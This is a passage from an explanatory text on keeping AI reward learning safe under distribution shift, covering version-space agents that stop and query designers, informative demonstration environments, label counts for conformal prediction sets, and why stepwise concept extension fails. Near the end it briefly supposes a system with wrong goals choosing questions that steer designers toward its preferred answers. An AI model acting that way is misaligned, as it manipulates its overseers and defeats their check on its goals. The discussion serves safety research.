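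If the surviving set contains $R^*$, every action the agent takes loses at most $\eta$ under $R^*$. After 50 actions, the total expected loss is at most $50\eta$, provided the person who takes over plays ideally. This bound holds after any covariate shift because the set still contains $R^*$, as long as the agent knows the dynamics well enough to compute the lists.

Suppose a level has a coin on a ledge and a wall further on, at the right-hand end. Fetching the coin first is ideal for "reach the coin" and nearly ideal for "reach the right-hand end", so the agent fetches it and then runs on to the wall. If the coin lies down a shaft with no way back to the wall, no action is nearly ideal for both goals, and the agent stops at the edge. But stopping in the middle of a jump or an operation may be the worst available action under one of the remaining reward functions, so the agent has to look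 ahead for places where it can stop safely.

When the agent stops, it can ask the designers about a situation on which the remaining candidates disagree. A correct answer removes at least one candidate. An agent that starts with 1,000 candidates therefore needs at most 999 answers in total, whatever situations it meets, and about ten if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. This limit depends on the class of candidates. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a class as basic as intervals on a line has no comparable guarantee when cases arrive one by one in an arbitrary order.

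### Demonstrations in varied environments

Designers can also collect new evidence before deployment. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert favours better actions to a known degree. The learner first cycles through the available environments until its estimate is reliable. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose demonstrations would be most informative about the weights that are still uncertain.

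After the first phase, the shortfall from the best policy in any of the available environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. The second theorem extends this to any dynamics, with an added error for combinations of weights that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce this error.

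In the earlier example with one weight for the coin and one for the right-hand end, ordinary levels cannot reveal the difference between the weights, but a single available environment with a displaced coin would. The guarantee for any dynamics therefore depends on what the designers choose to vary and on whether they include touching the coin among the features.

In one experiment, the learner received 100 demonstrations from a pool of ten environments that differed to varying degrees, and the researchers tested the learned rewards in 1,000 unseen environments. The worst shortfall was 0.126 when the learner chose environments by how informative they would be from the start, 0.196 when it took them in turn, and 0.244 when it stayed in one. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, choosing by information did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The learner often picked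 mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally worthless.

The best results came from skipping the first phase, although the theorems require that phase. The learner's confidence set contains the true weights with the stated probability only once the demonstrations are informative enough. Nobody can check when that happens, because the condition depends on the true weights.

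### How many new labels a useful set needs

Without demonstrations or a short list of candidates, designers can rate a sample from the new setting and calibrate again. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) ask how many ratings are needed for useful sets that meet the coverage target separately for each of the $K$ possible correct answers. A set that contains every answer needs no ratings, but it isn't useful. For CoinRun, the two answers are "success" and "failure", and requiring 90% coverage for each rules out a method that is always wrong about failures.

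Their procedure sorts the model's errors on new cases with a given correct answer and picks a threshold for that answer. For a confidence of $1-\delta$, a finite threshold requires

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

rated cases with that answer. With $K = 2$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this means 42 successes and 42 failures. If only 5% of the new levels end in failure, the designers have to rate about 840 levels to find 42 failures.

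The smallest finite threshold can still be far larger than necessary. Han and colleagues prove that getting every threshold within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal one takes a number of ratings per answer proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$, so halving the error takes four times as many. In the worst case, no procedure that fixes its sample in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Old labels and unlimited unlabelled cases can't replace the new ratings, by a version of the two-worlds argument.

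### Extending a concept in small steps

Designers could also extend the guarantee gradually. They could certify the system on levels with the coin one tile from the wall, use those levels to certify it at two tiles, and so on. But if each step may fail with probability 5%, 20 steps leave no guarantee, as with the driverless car's 20 episodes, because the failure probabilities can add up to 100%. Even if the failures were independent, all 20 steps would hold only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$).

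A 95% guarantee for all 20 steps requires a failure probability of 0.25% at each step, and a single conformal set at that level needs 399 rated cases. If the number of steps has no limit, the failure probability allowed at each step has to keep shrinking. Halving it at each step, starting from 2.5%, requires 39 rated cases for the first step and 20,479 for the tenth.

Extending a guarantee in small steps doesn't help without new ratings. Suppose a system labels the situations on which all its surviving candidates agree, adds these labels to its data and starts again. All the survivors already fit the new labels, so the set doesn't change. Assuming that the reward function is smooth doesn't help either, because small steps widen the interval exactly as much as one jump does.

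A more general argument holds that no procedure can keep extending labels safely from examples alone. If a system answered "yes" only when "yes" was true, and could always label at least one situation beyond its training data, then repeatedly adding the new label and retraining would eventually label every situation correctly. A few easy examples would then settle how to extend any human concept to any circumstance, with no further information about what people care about. But the same examples fit conflicting extensions, so the procedure must either have knowledge of human values built into it or stop at some point.

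Knowing where to stop may depend on values. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would work perfectly, but it would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond. Geometry alone doesn't distinguish these harmless changes from the fatal one. The difference is that people want a dog to go on living, while they only need a diamond to keep its looks and hardness.

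This argument doesn't rule out every kind of extension. A procedure could settle on a region that includes more than its examples but not every case, such as the examples' logical consequences. Ordinary cases might also contain enough information about people's values to determine where that region ends. But anyone who relies on this has to give a reason to believe it, and given the argument, that reason can't be that each step looked safe.

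### Putting the question to a person

Most of these methods eventually rely on a person to answer a question. In Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the question was a choice between two pictures. An advanced system may find that two abstract concepts in its model of the world no longer coincide, and it may be unable to show either one. It would then have no obvious way to ask the designers which one they meant.

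The system could use its own intelligence to find a good way to ask, but only if it were already trying to learn what the designers want. Its questions would then not be an independent check on its goals, because a system with the wrong goals could choose questions that lead to the answers it prefers.

People can also answer a clear question wrongly. Someone who has never heard that molecules can be left- or right-handed would think the mirrored dog looked healthy and approve the operation. A version-space method would then discard the candidate reward function that scored the dog correctly. Asking more people who lack the same knowledge would not help.
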